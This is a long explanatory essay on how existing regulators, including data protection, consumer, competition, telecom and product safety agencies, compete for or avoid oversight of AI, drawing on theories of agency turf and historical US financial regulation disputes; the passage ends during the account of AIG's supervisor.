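# Jurisdictional competition between existing regulators over who oversees AI

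## Why do several regulators already have a claim on AI?

Most countries have no single regulator for artificial intelligence (AI). Agencies set up for other purposes, such as protecting privacy, policing advertising or licensing telephone networks, apply their existing statutes to AI products and the companies that make or use them. Several agencies can therefore have power over the same chatbot. They may cooperate, compete for the case, or each leave it to the others. What each agency can do depends first on its jurisdiction, meaning the persons, activities and harms that a statute gives it power over.

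A regulator is a public body that a statute empowers to investigate private conduct, impose consequences and, often, write rules. It can act only where its statute gives it authority. Legislatures define that authority by sector, activity or harm, and often by some mixture. A telecom regulator supervises a sector, the companies that run networks. A data protection authority supervises an activity, the handling of personal information, whether by a hospital or a game studio. A consumer authority pursues a harm, the misleading or injuring of buyers, in almost any trade. People use AI in every sector, so a single use can fall under several regulators. When a telephone company runs a model on its customers' records to sell them a new contract, all three agencies may have a claim, even if no statute in the country mentions AI.

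*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) catalogues the rules that bear on general-purpose AI (models that can do many tasks and go into many products) and finds that existing sectoral regimes are one of the two main ways of governing it. Financial services account for 21 of the provisions, digital regulation for 17, cybersecurity for five and competition for four.

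### Five kinds of agency

**Data protection.** In Europe the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. AI developers do this when they train on web pages that mention people, and companies do it when customers type their details into a chatbot. Europe's national authorities agree common positions in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) extends their claim to the model itself, because training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it, or obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant. An authority that finds unlawful training can fine the developer,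 limit the processing, or order the developer to erase the dataset or, where proportionate, the model.

That is a drastic power, but it depends on whether and how a developer uses personal data. If the developer can show that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, however dangerous the model may be. A developer could also handle all personal data lawfully and still release a model that is very good at breaking into computers.

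**Consumer protection.** The main American example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in Section 5 of its founding statute. The FTC (2025) calls a practice deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Neither test depends on the technology. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and can require written reports from a company even without a specific law enforcement purpose. If it has "reason to believe" that someone is violating or has violated the law, it can issue a complaint or seek a court injunction. A company that breaks a final order faces civil penalties.

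The statute excludes banks, federal credit unions and common carriers such as telephone companies, and it covers corporations only if they operate for their own or their members' profit. The word "consumer" sets a broader limit, since a model that its developer uses only inside the company has no buyer to mislead. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, judges India's consumer statute adequate for AI cases insofar as the systems are consumer-facing.

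**Competition.** Section 5 also bans "unfair methods of competition", and another American statute, the Clayton Act, prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must notify the government of large mergers and wait before completing them, so officials can review them first. The FTC is the only federal agency with both consumer and competition powers across broad sectors of the economy. Many other countries split these powers between regulators, but Australia also gives both to one. The Australian regulator told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as shopping on a person's behalf) are a key focus. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it pointed to collusion between agents, entrenched market power and highly personalised prices, and acknowledged that it is unclear who is liable when an agent breaks the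 law.

Competition law cannot address a danger that does not harm competition. Ten developers could each sell a model that helps burglars and still compete with one another. The law can even hinder safety work. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the legal research institute LawAI, attributes a lack of cooperation on safety between AI companies to fear of antitrust enforcement.

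**Telecom.** The US Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission, and the UK's Communications Act 2003 is the main basis for the powers of its British counterpart, Ofcom. These agencies license operators, allocate radio spectrum and set duties on the reliability and security of networks. They have a claim on AI because operators now use it to route traffic, allocate bandwidth and detect fraud. Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the law of ten countries in *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* and found that telecom statutes rarely deal with AI-specific failures, such as an error by software that manages a network on its own. They also describe a bandwidth optimiser that meets telecom standards but breaches data protection rules, with no single authority to reconcile the two. Telecom law applies to those who run networks, so a chatbot company does not become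 an operator merely because its answers travel over one.

**Product safety.** Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required consumer products to be safe under normal or reasonably foreseeable use. National market surveillance authorities check products and can restrict or withdraw them. Whether these powers cover chatbots is disputed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) count "any item", tangible or not, as a product and list chatbots as an example. The Commission also interprets "health" to include mental health, so a product should not cause depression or anxiety.

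The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) calls the inclusion of pure software questionable, given the regulation's legislative history. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the same lawmakers wrote standalone software into the revised Product Liability Directive at about the same time, but left it out of this regulation's definition. This is a strong argument against including it, and the Commission itself concedes that only the legal text is binding. Until a court rules, an authority that withdraws a chatbot from the market takes a legal risk. The regulation also excludes services but covers products that consumers use while receiving a service, so it is unclear whether it covers a chatbot on a website.

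### The model, the system and the business that uses it

"AI" in these statutes can mean a model, a system or the use of a system, and a different company often controls each. A model is the product of training. It becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A business, which European law calls the deployer, then puts the system to use. Nannini and colleagues point out that under the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law specifically on AI, an agent running on another company's model creates two separate legal objects, and the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer each have separate duties. The older agencies' authority covers these three layers unevenly.

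| Agency | Model | System | Business that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Training on personal data; personal data left in the parameters | Prompts, outputs and logs | Its reasons and legal basis for using people's data |
| Consumer protection | Mainly the developer's claims to consumers | Misleading design or answers | What it tells and sells to consumers |
| Competition | Mergers and market power among developers | Agents that collude | Pricing and dealings with rivals |
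| Telecom | Rarely | AI that runs a network | Network operators |
| Product safety | Rarely, since a bare model is a component | Consumer products that contain AI; chatbots, on the Commission's reading | Manufacturers, importers and sellers |

Most of the claims fall in the two right-hand columns. Nannini and colleagues worked through one scenario for each of eight EU laws other than the AI Act. In every scenario, the law was triggered by an external effect of the agent, not by its internal design: the data it touched, the place where it published, the sector in which it operated, or the damage it did. Only data protection and competition authorities have a firm claim over the model layer, and neither claim is based on what the model can do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, published a proposal to regulate a fourth object instead, the large company that develops the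 most powerful models, on the ground that rules for models or for uses may miss the most distinctive risks.

### Overlap, gap and supervision

Jurisdictions overlap when two or more agencies have power over the same conduct. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes two ways the US Congress creates such overlaps, although lawyers tend to assume that each issue has one agency. Congress may divide a subject between agencies on purpose, or a new statutory programme may conflict with an old one. In one such conflict, the federal energy regulator and the commodity futures regulator litigated against each other in federal court. According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, the law professors Freeman and Rossi think administrative law had neglected the problem of fragmented and overlapping delegations because it focused on single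 agencies.

A gap is conduct that no agency has both the power and the duty to supervise. Overlaps and gaps can exist side by side in one product, because agencies crowd around the harms that their statutes describe. (Why they seek some powers and avoid others is a separate matter.)

The gap that matters most here involves capability risk, the danger that comes from what a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack or acting against instructions, whatever product contains it. The idea goes back at least to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which used "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Statutes that apply only after an effect occurs are poorly suited to capability risk, because the capability exists before anyone has used it.

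A risk counts as supervised only when some body meets four conditions.

- **A duty to look.** The GDPR makes national authorities responsible for monitoring its application. The FTC, by contrast, "may" investigate, and nobody is in breach if it does not.
- **Access to information.** Reporting rules can fail here. In LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the institute examines an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the definition of a serious incident written for AI systems, it finds no duty to report, because "property" appears to mean physical objects and nothing physical broke.
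- **Staff who can judge it.** The Indian working paper reports no AI-related consumer cases in the courts, and suggests that weak technical capacity among enforcers and low awareness among consumers may be the reasons.
- **Power to order a correction.** The erasure of a model under the GDPR is an example, though only for a breach of data protection law.

An agency must meet all four conditions to supervise the risk. A well-staffed agency without access to the model has only public information to go on, and even an agency with full access can only object to the problems it finds if it has no power to order changes.

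### One chatbot, three harms

Suppose an online electronics shop sells in Europe and the United States and has an AI shopping assistant on its website. The shop bought the assistant from a software company, which built it on a model from a large AI developer. Three things go wrong in one week.

On Monday the assistant shows one customer another customer's address and order history. In Europe, the data protection authority has jurisdiction over this leak. The shop is responsible because it decides why and how to use the data. Spain's authority confirmed in February 2026 guidance, which Nannini and colleagues discuss, that an agent's autonomy does not remove the deploying organisation's legal responsibility. If the address came from the model's parameters rather than the shop's database, the authority could pursue the developer too. In the United States, which has no general federal data protection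 statute, the FTC could act if the shop had promised to keep the data confidential.

If an AI assistant tells a buyer that a laptop has a three-year guarantee when it has a one-year guarantee, the case clearly falls within a consumer authority's remit, because the statement is material and would mislead a reasonable person. If the assistant had chosen that false statement by analysing the buyer's browsing history, the data protection authority would also have a claim to oversee the case.

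On Friday a user persuades the assistant to write a program that locks a company's files until it pays a ransom, and uses it against a haulage firm. The police can prosecute the user. Finding an agency with power over the assistant is harder:

- The data protection authority can look into any personal data that the attack exposed, which leads it mainly to the haulage firm's own security. Writing the program may have involved no personal data beyond the user's account.
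- The consumer authority has no deceived buyer, since the user got exactly what he wanted, and the victim is a business. It might have a case if the shop or the developer had advertised safeguards that did not exist, but that would be a case about the advertisement.
- The competition authority has no loss of competition to pursue.
- The telecom regulator can ask whether the network stayed secure. It did.
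- The market surveillance authority must first establish that the assistant is a product, and then that it endangered the health or safety of consumers. Locked files at a haulage firm hardly meet that test.

Europe's newer Cyber Resilience Act covers standalone software, although a purely web-based assistant may fall outside it. The act is meant to protect software from attack. As Nannini and colleagues read it, the act cannot require that an AI agent not harm people through normal operation or foreseeable misuse. For agents that are neither high-risk under the AI Act nor part of a physical product, they call this "a gap that no ex-ante regime currently fills", meaning no regime that applies before the harm occurs.

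Even an agency that found a legal basis to act would probably act against the wrong company. An order to the shop would fix one assistant, but every other system that runs on the model could still write malicious code. The model's developer is best placed to change that. The AI Act gives an AI Office within the Commission supervision of general-purpose models themselves, an arrangement with few counterparts elsewhere.

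American specialists disagree about how far regulators' older powers can stretch. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that relying on existing powers is the most effective approach to safe AI systems, at least in the near term, though it identifies areas that may need new law. LawAI considered whether existing authorities could support a narrower and more demanding task, a regime to track and license the hardware, creation and release of frontier models, and its short answer was "no". It ranked the FTC's consumer powers among the more promising tools, with antitrust law and the Communications Act lower down. The two positions are compatible. CSET's fits the leaked address and the false guarantee, which existing statutes already cover. The ransom program is closer to LawAI's problem, because preventing it means examining the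 model before anyone has been harmed.

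## Why do agencies fight for some powers and avoid others?

An agency with jurisdiction over a chatbot is rarely required to act. The FTC can investigate an AI company or spend the same staff hours on gym contracts, and most regulators have similar discretion. Those choices determine which overlaps in jurisdiction become disputes and which gaps in oversight remain, so it helps to know what agency leaders want.

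Economists first guessed that agencies want to grow. William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials pursue a mix of salary, perks, reputation, power and flexibility, and that a larger budget helps them get nearly all of these. An agency with these motives would accept any new field it was offered, including AI. In *Designing Agencies*, Gersen (2011) surveyed the research and found only mixed support for this theory. He reports that specialists agree nobody knows what a typical agency is trying to maximise.

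Agencies also turn power down. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) insisted that it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases until the Supreme Court ruled otherwise in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it had authority over tobacco, but later claimed it. Gersen calls this "under-reaching" and suggests that the agencies may have valued autonomy more than regulatory power. Politics could also explain some of it, since presidents choose the heads of both agencies.

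### Autonomy, reputation and turf

The political scientist James Q. Wilson put autonomy at the centre of his account in *Bureaucracy* (1989). Executives, he argued, care less about the size of their agency than about having a field to themselves, even a small one. He called this field "turf", meaning an agency's distinctive jurisdiction or mission. *Friend or Foe?* (Busuioc, 2015) quotes his rules for keeping it: look for tasks that nobody else performs, fight organisations that try to perform yours, avoid new tasks far from the core mission, and "be wary of joint or cooperative ventures".

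These rules imply that a data protection authority would resist a new AI agency that wants to investigate leaks of personal data, because investigating leaks is the authority's core work. It would be much less eager to test whether a model can write ransomware, because that requires security engineers, whom it probably does not employ.

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the Food and Drug Administration, traced an agency's autonomy to its reputation, which he defined as what its audiences believe about its unique capacities, roles and obligations. A strong reputation brings public support and protects the agency from attack, which lets it act independently. But audiences can reward only the competence they see, and they punish the failures they see. An agency that fines a company for a leak has a result to announce. An agency that tests a model and gets a dangerous capability fixed in time has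 a harder time taking credit, because the harm never happens. If its testers miss the capability and disaster follows, the agency gets the blame.

Busuioc applied this reasoning to two similar EU agencies that fared very differently. Europol helps national police forces fight serious cross-border crime, and Frontex helps national border guards control the EU's outer borders. Both work in fields that governments are reluctant to give up control over, and both depend on national authorities for information or staff but cannot compel them to help. Busuioc conducted 21 interviews with people who worked in or with the agencies, including five current or former directors and deputy directors, and also drew on legal documents, evaluations and earlier research.

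The police were reluctant to send data to Europol, because an officer earns credit by solving cases at home and sharing the data risks letting somebody else make the breakthrough. One respondent said the hero in law enforcement is "the guy who solves the case". Other respondents said investigators feared that Europol would find leads in several more countries and make a simple case difficult. According to a 2008 House of Lords report that Busuioc cites, up to 80% of two-country exchanges between liaison offices bypassed Europol's formal systems.

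Border guards cooperated far more readily. Most EU countries no longer check travellers at their shared borders, so a failure at the Greek frontier can cause an asylum backlog in Sweden. National authorities therefore needed one another's help to do their own jobs. They could also accept that help without losing the work or the credit to Frontex. The host country stayed in charge of each joint operation, and the extra guards came from other member states because Frontex had none of its own.

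The most telling evidence concerns a proposal to give Frontex its own border guards. National officials objected, and one warned that "the problem of Europol can become the problem of Frontex". The agency and the field were the same as before, and only the prospect of a rival was new. But this evidence consists of a few remarks about a proposal, which are weaker evidence than how officials acted. Two cases also can't fully separate reputation from need, because national border guards needed help, while most police work has no foreign element. Busuioc accepts that interdependence mattered but argues that it worked through reputation.

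Foley (2016), in *Why Inter-Agency Operations*, attributes differences in counterterrorism cooperation between the United States and Britain to national institutions and ingrained routines. He criticises accounts that emphasise bureaucratic politics because they can lead to unrealistic reforms. If Foley is right, a regulator that has never examined software may continue to ignore it even when offered credit for examining it. Reuben and co-authors modelled turf wars as a game and ran it in a laboratory. Collaboration did not simply rise or fall with the size of the reward, so a government cannot count on larger rewards to increase cooperation.

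### Why legislatures divide the work

Agencies seek and avoid powers within limits that legislators set. According to Gersen, legislators decide how many agencies receive a power (exclusivity) and how much of the field it covers (completeness). Giving several agencies the same power creates overlap, while leaving part of the field to no agency creates a gap, which Gersen calls "underlap". A single statute can do both, for example by letting three agencies act against misleading chatbots but none examine the underlying model.

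Legislators may leave the boundaries between agencies' powers vague on purpose, to give each agency a reason to build expertise and claim jurisdiction before a rival does. This may set off an undesirable race to be first, and it works only if agencies want jurisdiction. An agency that would rather stay out can use the ambiguity as a credible legal argument for doing so.

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) collects several further explanations for why the US Congress splits authority among agencies. Each congressional committee oversees particular agencies, and its members want those agencies to get a share of any new power. Shared responsibility also lets members claim credit for successes and blame somebody else's agency for failures. On a more generous reading, Congress wants the expertise of several agencies, or wants to force an industry to lobby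 all of them instead of capturing one.

Lawmakers can also divide authority as a compromise. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president are bargaining over emission limits for cars. The EPA alone would put more weight on the environment than they can all accept, and the road safety agency alone would put too much on protecting established carmakers. Creating a new agency would cost a great deal. Giving the power to both existing agencies may produce a result in between that all three prefer to doing nothing. Freeman and Rossi stress that this model explains only why lawmakers might choose to share authority. The two agencies may still settle on a different result.

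Many overlaps are accidents. One Congress adds a programme to what an earlier Congress built, and then a court reads an old statute in a new way. The greenhouse gas ruling, for instance, extended the EPA's power over vehicle emissions to those gases, which created a potential overlap with the road safety agency's fuel economy rules. Committees, agencies and their clients then defend what they have. Freeman and Rossi note that the result can be a regime nobody would vote for again, even if members voted for every piece of it. The existence of a division is therefore poor evidence that anyone designed it to handle the dangers it now covers.

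### Is a second regulator worth having?

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap, which its critics usually call waste. He borrowed his argument from engineering, where a jet with several engines can land safely if one fails. Freeman and Rossi give a regulatory equivalent. If the agency in charge of offshore drilling neglects its safety rules, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig may still find the fault.

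Suppose, for illustration, that two agencies each catch 80% of dangerous failures, and that their mistakes are independent of each other. Both miss the same failure only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so together they catch 96%. In general, if each catches a share *p* of failures, together they catch 1 − (1 − *p*)².

Unlike a backup engine, an agency might work less hard because another one exists. Suppose one diligent agency would catch 80% of failures. Two agencies that each relax to 50% would together catch 75%, assuming they miss failures independently, and the public would pay for both. Each would have to catch about 55% for the pair to match the diligent agency. With five agencies, that threshold falls to about 28%, but each might also relax further with four others to rely on.

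Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, turned this objection into a formal model. Earlier work had treated what agencies do as fixed. In Ting's game a political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies then choose their policies or how hard to work, and they may want something different from what the principal wants. Gersen summarises the results:

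- When the agencies' aims are close to the legislature's, they free-ride on each other, and redundancy makes the outcome worse.
- When their aims are far from the legislature's, redundancy brings policy closer to what the legislature wants.
- When the game repeats and the legislature can credibly threaten to shut an agency down, even unfriendly agencies compete to please it.

Duplication is least useful between agencies that already agree with the legislature's aims, which weakens the hope that several well-meaning regulators will add up to a safe system. The threat of closure is also weak against a data protection or telecom regulator, which has plenty of other work and would survive losing its AI role.

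Free-riding is worst when nobody can tell who did the work. Gersen points out that legislators often see a single success or failure that several agencies produced jointly. If a year passes without a major AI-assisted cyberattack, legislators can't tell from that which of five regulators were paying attention, if any.

Even two hard-working agencies can fail together if they look at the same evidence. Redundancy helps most when errors are uncorrelated, and regulators that both read a developer's own safety disclosures will both miss whatever the disclosures omit. Suppose the disclosures reveal 90% of dangerous failures. An agency that spots eight in nine of the disclosed failures still catches 80% overall, as before. Two such agencies together catch 0.9 × (1 − (1/9)²), or about 89%, instead of the 96% they would catch if all their errors were independent.

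| What the two agencies rely on | Each catches | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inspections, both diligent | 80% | 96% |
| Independent inspections, both relaxed | 50% | 75% |
| The same disclosures, covering 90% of failures, both diligent | 80% | 89% |
| The same disclosures, covering 90% of failures, both relaxed | 50% | 72% |
| The same disclosures, covering 80% of failures, both perfect readers | 80% | 80% |

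When a danger lies inside the model, a separate source of information can matter more than another regulator. Agencies that rely on the same disclosures can't catch more than the developer reveals, so the second regulator in the bottom row adds nothing. The failures missing from the disclosures will tend to be those that the developer overlooked or preferred not to report. If the second regulator, which reads the disclosures perfectly, were replaced by a mediocre agency that tests models itself, finds only half of all failures, and errs independently of the disclosures, the share of failures caught would rise from 80% to 90%.

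### When many could act and nobody does

Ting's agencies already have the task, whereas *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), by the law professor William Buzbee, deals with problems that no one in particular has to handle. In the tragedy of the commons, herders ruin a shared pasture because each keeps the gain from an extra cow but shares the damage with everyone else. Buzbee described something like the reverse, in which many bodies could regulate a problem but underuse the opportunity.

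His argument concerns problems that no single regulator's jurisdiction covers, such as urban sprawl, over which local, state and federal regulators each have some power. The first regulator to act has to pay for staff and lawsuits and take on the political fight. The benefits go largely to people outside its usual constituency, and it may not get the credit. A regulator that stays out can point to all the others that could have acted. Citizens who want something done don't know whom to press, so pressure on any one regulator stays weak. Adding another possible regulator can therefore make action less likely.

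The ransomware in the shopping assistant example has this structure. Each agency had a partial claim, over the exposed data or an advertised safeguard, and each could reasonably say that the main problem fell outside its remit. But agencies sometimes rush into areas that no regulator has claimed, so having many possible regulators is not enough to cause neglect. The difference is probably how much credit an agency can expect. Agencies compete for a problem that offers a quick, popular case, but wait for one another to take on an expensive one with no obvious victim.

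### What coordination can repair

Freeman and Rossi recommend coordinating agencies rather than merging them, because they think a merger can create as many problems as it solves. Their weakest tool is voluntary consultation. A statute can make consultation mandatory, require a public response to the other agency's comments, or make the other agency's position the default unless there is good reason to depart from it. The strongest form requires the other agency's agreement, which effectively gives that agency a veto. Agencies can also sign agreements that divide up their responsibilities, or write rules jointly, as the EPA and the road safety agency did. The president can also coordinate agencies through White House councils and reviews of draft rules.

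These tools work only on powers that agencies already have. An agreement between a consumer authority and a telecom regulator can settle who handles a complaint about a misleading chatbot, but it cannot give either of them the power to inspect a model if neither statute does. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, make a related distinction between whether agencies' powers overlap and whether the agencies coordinate. Agencies may work together every day or never speak to each other, whether or not their powers overlap. A government that mistakes a lack of coordination for overlap may abolish a useful second check when it only needed to get the agencies to coordinate.

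Requiring agencies to coordinate also has limits. According to *Congress's Agency Coordination*, most US statutes on agency coordination make it mandatory and give an agency that Congress favours wide discretion to organise it. EU law also formally required national police forces to cooperate, but they still withheld their data from Europol. Freeman and Rossi expect coordination to work better where power was originally divided by accident or through genuine compromise. If legislators divided it to benefit their own constituents, they will resist efforts to recombine it.

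### Predictions for AI

If Wilson and Carpenter are right, we should expect agencies to move first on AI harms that resemble their old cases and have identifiable victims. A data protection authority would act on leaks, for example, and a consumer authority on false claims. They would act without waiting for a new statute and object when another body tried to take such cases. If regulators often passed over easy cases in their own field, or volunteered to lead on AI problems far from their expertise, that would count against the theory.

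The same reasoning implies that agencies will avoid tasks that are costly and technical and that bring blame when they go wrong. Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities closely fits this description. Agencies are therefore likely to read their statutes narrowly, ask for money before accepting responsibility, or suggest that another body is better placed to do the testing. Two established regulators competing for the job would be strong evidence against this prediction, as would an established regulator hiring a testing team before any law required it.

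Mandates that come with generous funding are an especially useful test because the theories predict different responses to them. An agency that wants to grow, as Niskanen supposed, will accept such a mandate at once. An agency that wants to protect its reputation will instead bargain to limit what it can be held accountable for, and may decline.

Busuioc's findings suggest that authorities will welcome a central AI body that lends them experts and leaves cases in their hands, but resist one that takes over prominent cases. If they willingly gave up investigations that would have built their reputations, that would be evidence against the reputation account. In *Turf wars in government administration*, Finke (2020) derives a similar prediction that cooperation between departments of the European Commission will be efficient if managers care about the quality of policy, and wasteful if they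 compete for turf.

Staying out should become the riskier choice for an agency after a scandal, if the public blames regulators for doing nothing. Agencies that did little before a widely reported incident and much more after it would fit the theory, while agencies that worked steadily on a danger the press ignores would not.

An agency's inaction is weak evidence that it wanted to avoid a power, because it may have lacked the legal authority or the money, or its minister may have told it to keep out. Better evidence comes from cases where the agency had an arguable power and the means to use it. When a government assigns a task to an agency, the choice shows what ministers wanted rather than what the agency wanted, unless there is evidence that the agency sought or resisted the task. Reputation can also explain any outcome after the event, because an observer can always say that an agency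 took a task for the credit or refused it to avoid blame. To test that explanation, the observer has to decide beforehand which tasks are central to each agency and whose approval it needs.

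## What did earlier conflicts between regulators leave unsupervised?

Disputes over which U.S. regulator oversees a new product began long before AI. Four of them, over financial derivatives, mobile broadband, genetically engineered organisms and cigarettes, are documented well enough to show what went unsupervised, for how long, and with what consequences. They can also be used to test whether turf fights cause such gaps, because in most of them the agencies hardly fought each other.

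### Securities or futures?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares, bonds and other securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The split was easy to apply while most futures concerned crops. GAO's *CFTC and SEC* (2000), a report by the congressional audit office, traces the agencies' conflict over jurisdiction to 1974, when Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over futures but preserved the SEC's existing power over securities. Congress also widened "commodity" to include practically anything, so a bond was now both a commodity and a security.

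The first product to fall on the boundary between the two agencies was the Ginnie Mae, a certificate that pays its owner a share of the repayments on a pool of home loans. It loses value when interest rates rise, so owners wanted a way to pass that risk on. In October 1975 the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, began trading futures on Ginnie Maes with the CFTC's approval. Within a month the SEC's chairman, Hills (1975), wrote to the CFTC about the contracts, which the SEC called securities and the CFTC called futures. The disagreement stayed unresolved for five years. In February 1981 the SEC let a rival exchange trade options on the same certificates. An option gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell at a set price. The Board of Trade went to court to stop the options trading.

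The exchange had a large business to protect, since traders there sold about 2.3 million Ginnie Mae futures in 1981, each covering $100,000 of mortgage debt. The agencies were more willing to compromise than the exchanges. In December 1981 their chairmen, John Shad of the SEC and Philip Johnson of the CFTC, announced the Shad-Johnson accord, which gave the SEC authority over options on securities and the CFTC authority over futures on stock indexes. The exchanges kept suing, and when the SEC approved options on Treasury securities under the accord, two futures exchanges promptly took it to court (SEC, 1982).

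In March 1982, Chief Judge Cummings (1982) of the Seventh Circuit held in *Board of Trade v. Securities and Exchange Commission* that options on Ginnie Mae certificates fell within the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction. But the CFTC had suspended all commodity options in 1978 after persistent abuses, and Congress had confirmed the suspension. So the SEC had approved the trade without the power to do so, and the CFTC's ban was still in force. A dissenting judge spoke of a "jurisdictional muddle" and objected that the ruling threw the agencies' new agreement into disarray. Congress wrote the agreement into law in January 1983, with one substantial addition, an SEC veto over new stock index futures.

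The accord also banned futures on the shares of any single company. Traders might have bought these futures instead of the shares to escape securities rules, such as those on insider trading. Both agencies meant the ban to be temporary and promised to study the accord. SEC officials told GAO that the study was due after five years, but other studies took priority after the stock market fell sharply in 1987 and 1989, and nobody did this one. The ban lasted until December 2000.

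The ban left no lawful trade to supervise, but investors could place much the same bet elsewhere. GAO counted options on more than 2,600 stocks on American exchanges and futures on at least 189 foreign stocks on nine foreign exchanges. Dealers also sold equity swaps, private contracts whose payments follow the price of a stock or an index. These swaps had a face value of about $146 billion worldwide at the end of 1998. The SEC supervised the options, but the swaps traded on no exchange and had little oversight.

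The ban seems to have done little harm. According to a CFTC synopsis, the deal that replaced it placed single-stock futures under joint jurisdiction. Two new markets opened to trade them. *Solving the Mystery of Stock Futures*, by one of the accord's two namesakes, reports that one soon closed. The other closed in 2020. Few people may have wanted the product, or it may have arrived twenty years too late.

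### Swaps, and the agency that asked about them

In a swap, two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a currency. Banks arranged swaps "over the counter", directly with customers and each other rather than on an exchange. This was legally risky because the 1974 law required futures to trade on a regulated exchange. If a court decided that a swap was really a future, the contract might be illegal and the losing side could refuse to pay. In 1993 the CFTC reduced this risk by exempting many swaps between large, sophisticated parties from most of its rules, though it kept its powers over fraud and manipulation.

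Large losses followed. Orange County, California, went bankrupt after speculating in derivatives, and Procter & Gamble sued the bank that had sold it ruinous contracts. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009 to explain the 2008 crash, recalls that the audit office warned at the time that a few dealers dominated the market. The office said that the sudden failure of one dealer could endanger the others, including insured banks.

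In May 1998 the CFTC, then under Brooksley Born, published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), which requested comments on whether the 1993 exemption still made sense but changed no rule. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC responded the same day. In their statement (Treasury Department, 1998), they expressed "grave concerns" and wrote, "We seriously question the scope of the CFTC's jurisdiction in this area." They then asked Congress to suspend the CFTC's power to act.

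Some of this was a real legal problem. As the SEC told Congress, the CFTC could regulate swaps only by concluding that they were futures or commodity options, which was what banks feared. Some of it was probably a contest over jurisdiction. The CFTC had exclusive jurisdiction over futures, and courts had twice barred the SEC from regulating products on that ground. In the second case, in 1989, the Chicago appeals court found that a new product based on a basket of shares was both a security and a future, and ruled that the SEC therefore could not regulate it. If swaps were futures too, the SEC could lose authority over any that involved securities.

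Yet none of the three objectors wanted to regulate swaps. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan testified that, apart from the existing supervision of banks and securities firms, regulating derivatives privately negotiated by professionals "is unnecessary". *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998), given to a Senate committee that July, opposed the Treasury's bill on the ground that it would stop the CFTC from acting.

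Two months later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly defaulted. *Deregulation* (Born, 2011) puts the face value of the fund's derivatives at $1.25 trillion, on less than $5 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue by fourteen of the fund's trading partners. Neither those partners nor any federal regulator had known how large the fund's positions were. Congress still passed the moratorium on CFTC action a few weeks later.

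Born resigned in 1999. That November the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC under its new chairman, issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999). The group unanimously urged Congress to exclude most swaps between sophisticated parties from the CFTC's statute. Near the end of the report, it considered who supervised the dealers. Most belonged to banks or securities firms, but a few belonged to insurance, finance or energy companies, which neither banking nor securities regulators covered, a gap that would matter almost nine years later. The group proposed no legislation for these few because they had a small share of the market and their trading partners seemed to keep them careful. It thought "continued monitoring" appropriate but did not say who should do it.

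Congress largely took their advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000. The act ended the CFTC's jurisdiction over these swaps and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them. The SEC kept only the power to pursue fraud in swaps based on securities.

### AIG and its supervisor

Credit default swaps did most of the damage. The buyer makes regular payments, and the seller promises to cover the loss if some borrower defaults. This is very close to insurance, and state regulators make insurers hold reserves against claims. But before the 2000 statute passed, New York's insurance department had decided that a swap was not insurance if its buyer did not own the underlying debt. The statute then kept state regulators from supervising credit default swaps at all, so the swaps were not regulated as futures, securities or insurance.

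AIG, the largest American insurance company, sold these swaps through its subsidiary AIG Financial Products. By the time the subsidiary stopped selling new swaps on mortgage debt in December 2005, it had about $80 billion outstanding. AIG set aside no reserves for them and put up no collateral at the start. As house prices fell, the buyers demanded collateral. When the rating agencies downgraded AIG in September 2008, the demands exceeded its cash. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion on 16 September, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion.

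AIG did have a supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw the parent companies of savings banks. AIG had opened a savings bank in 2000. The bank had $1.1 billion in assets, roughly a thousandth of the group's, but the OTS wanted to supervise the whole group. European law required foreign financial groups to have such a supervisor in their home country, and the chapter on the rescue in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* describes how the OTS worked to persuade the European Union that it could do this for AIG.

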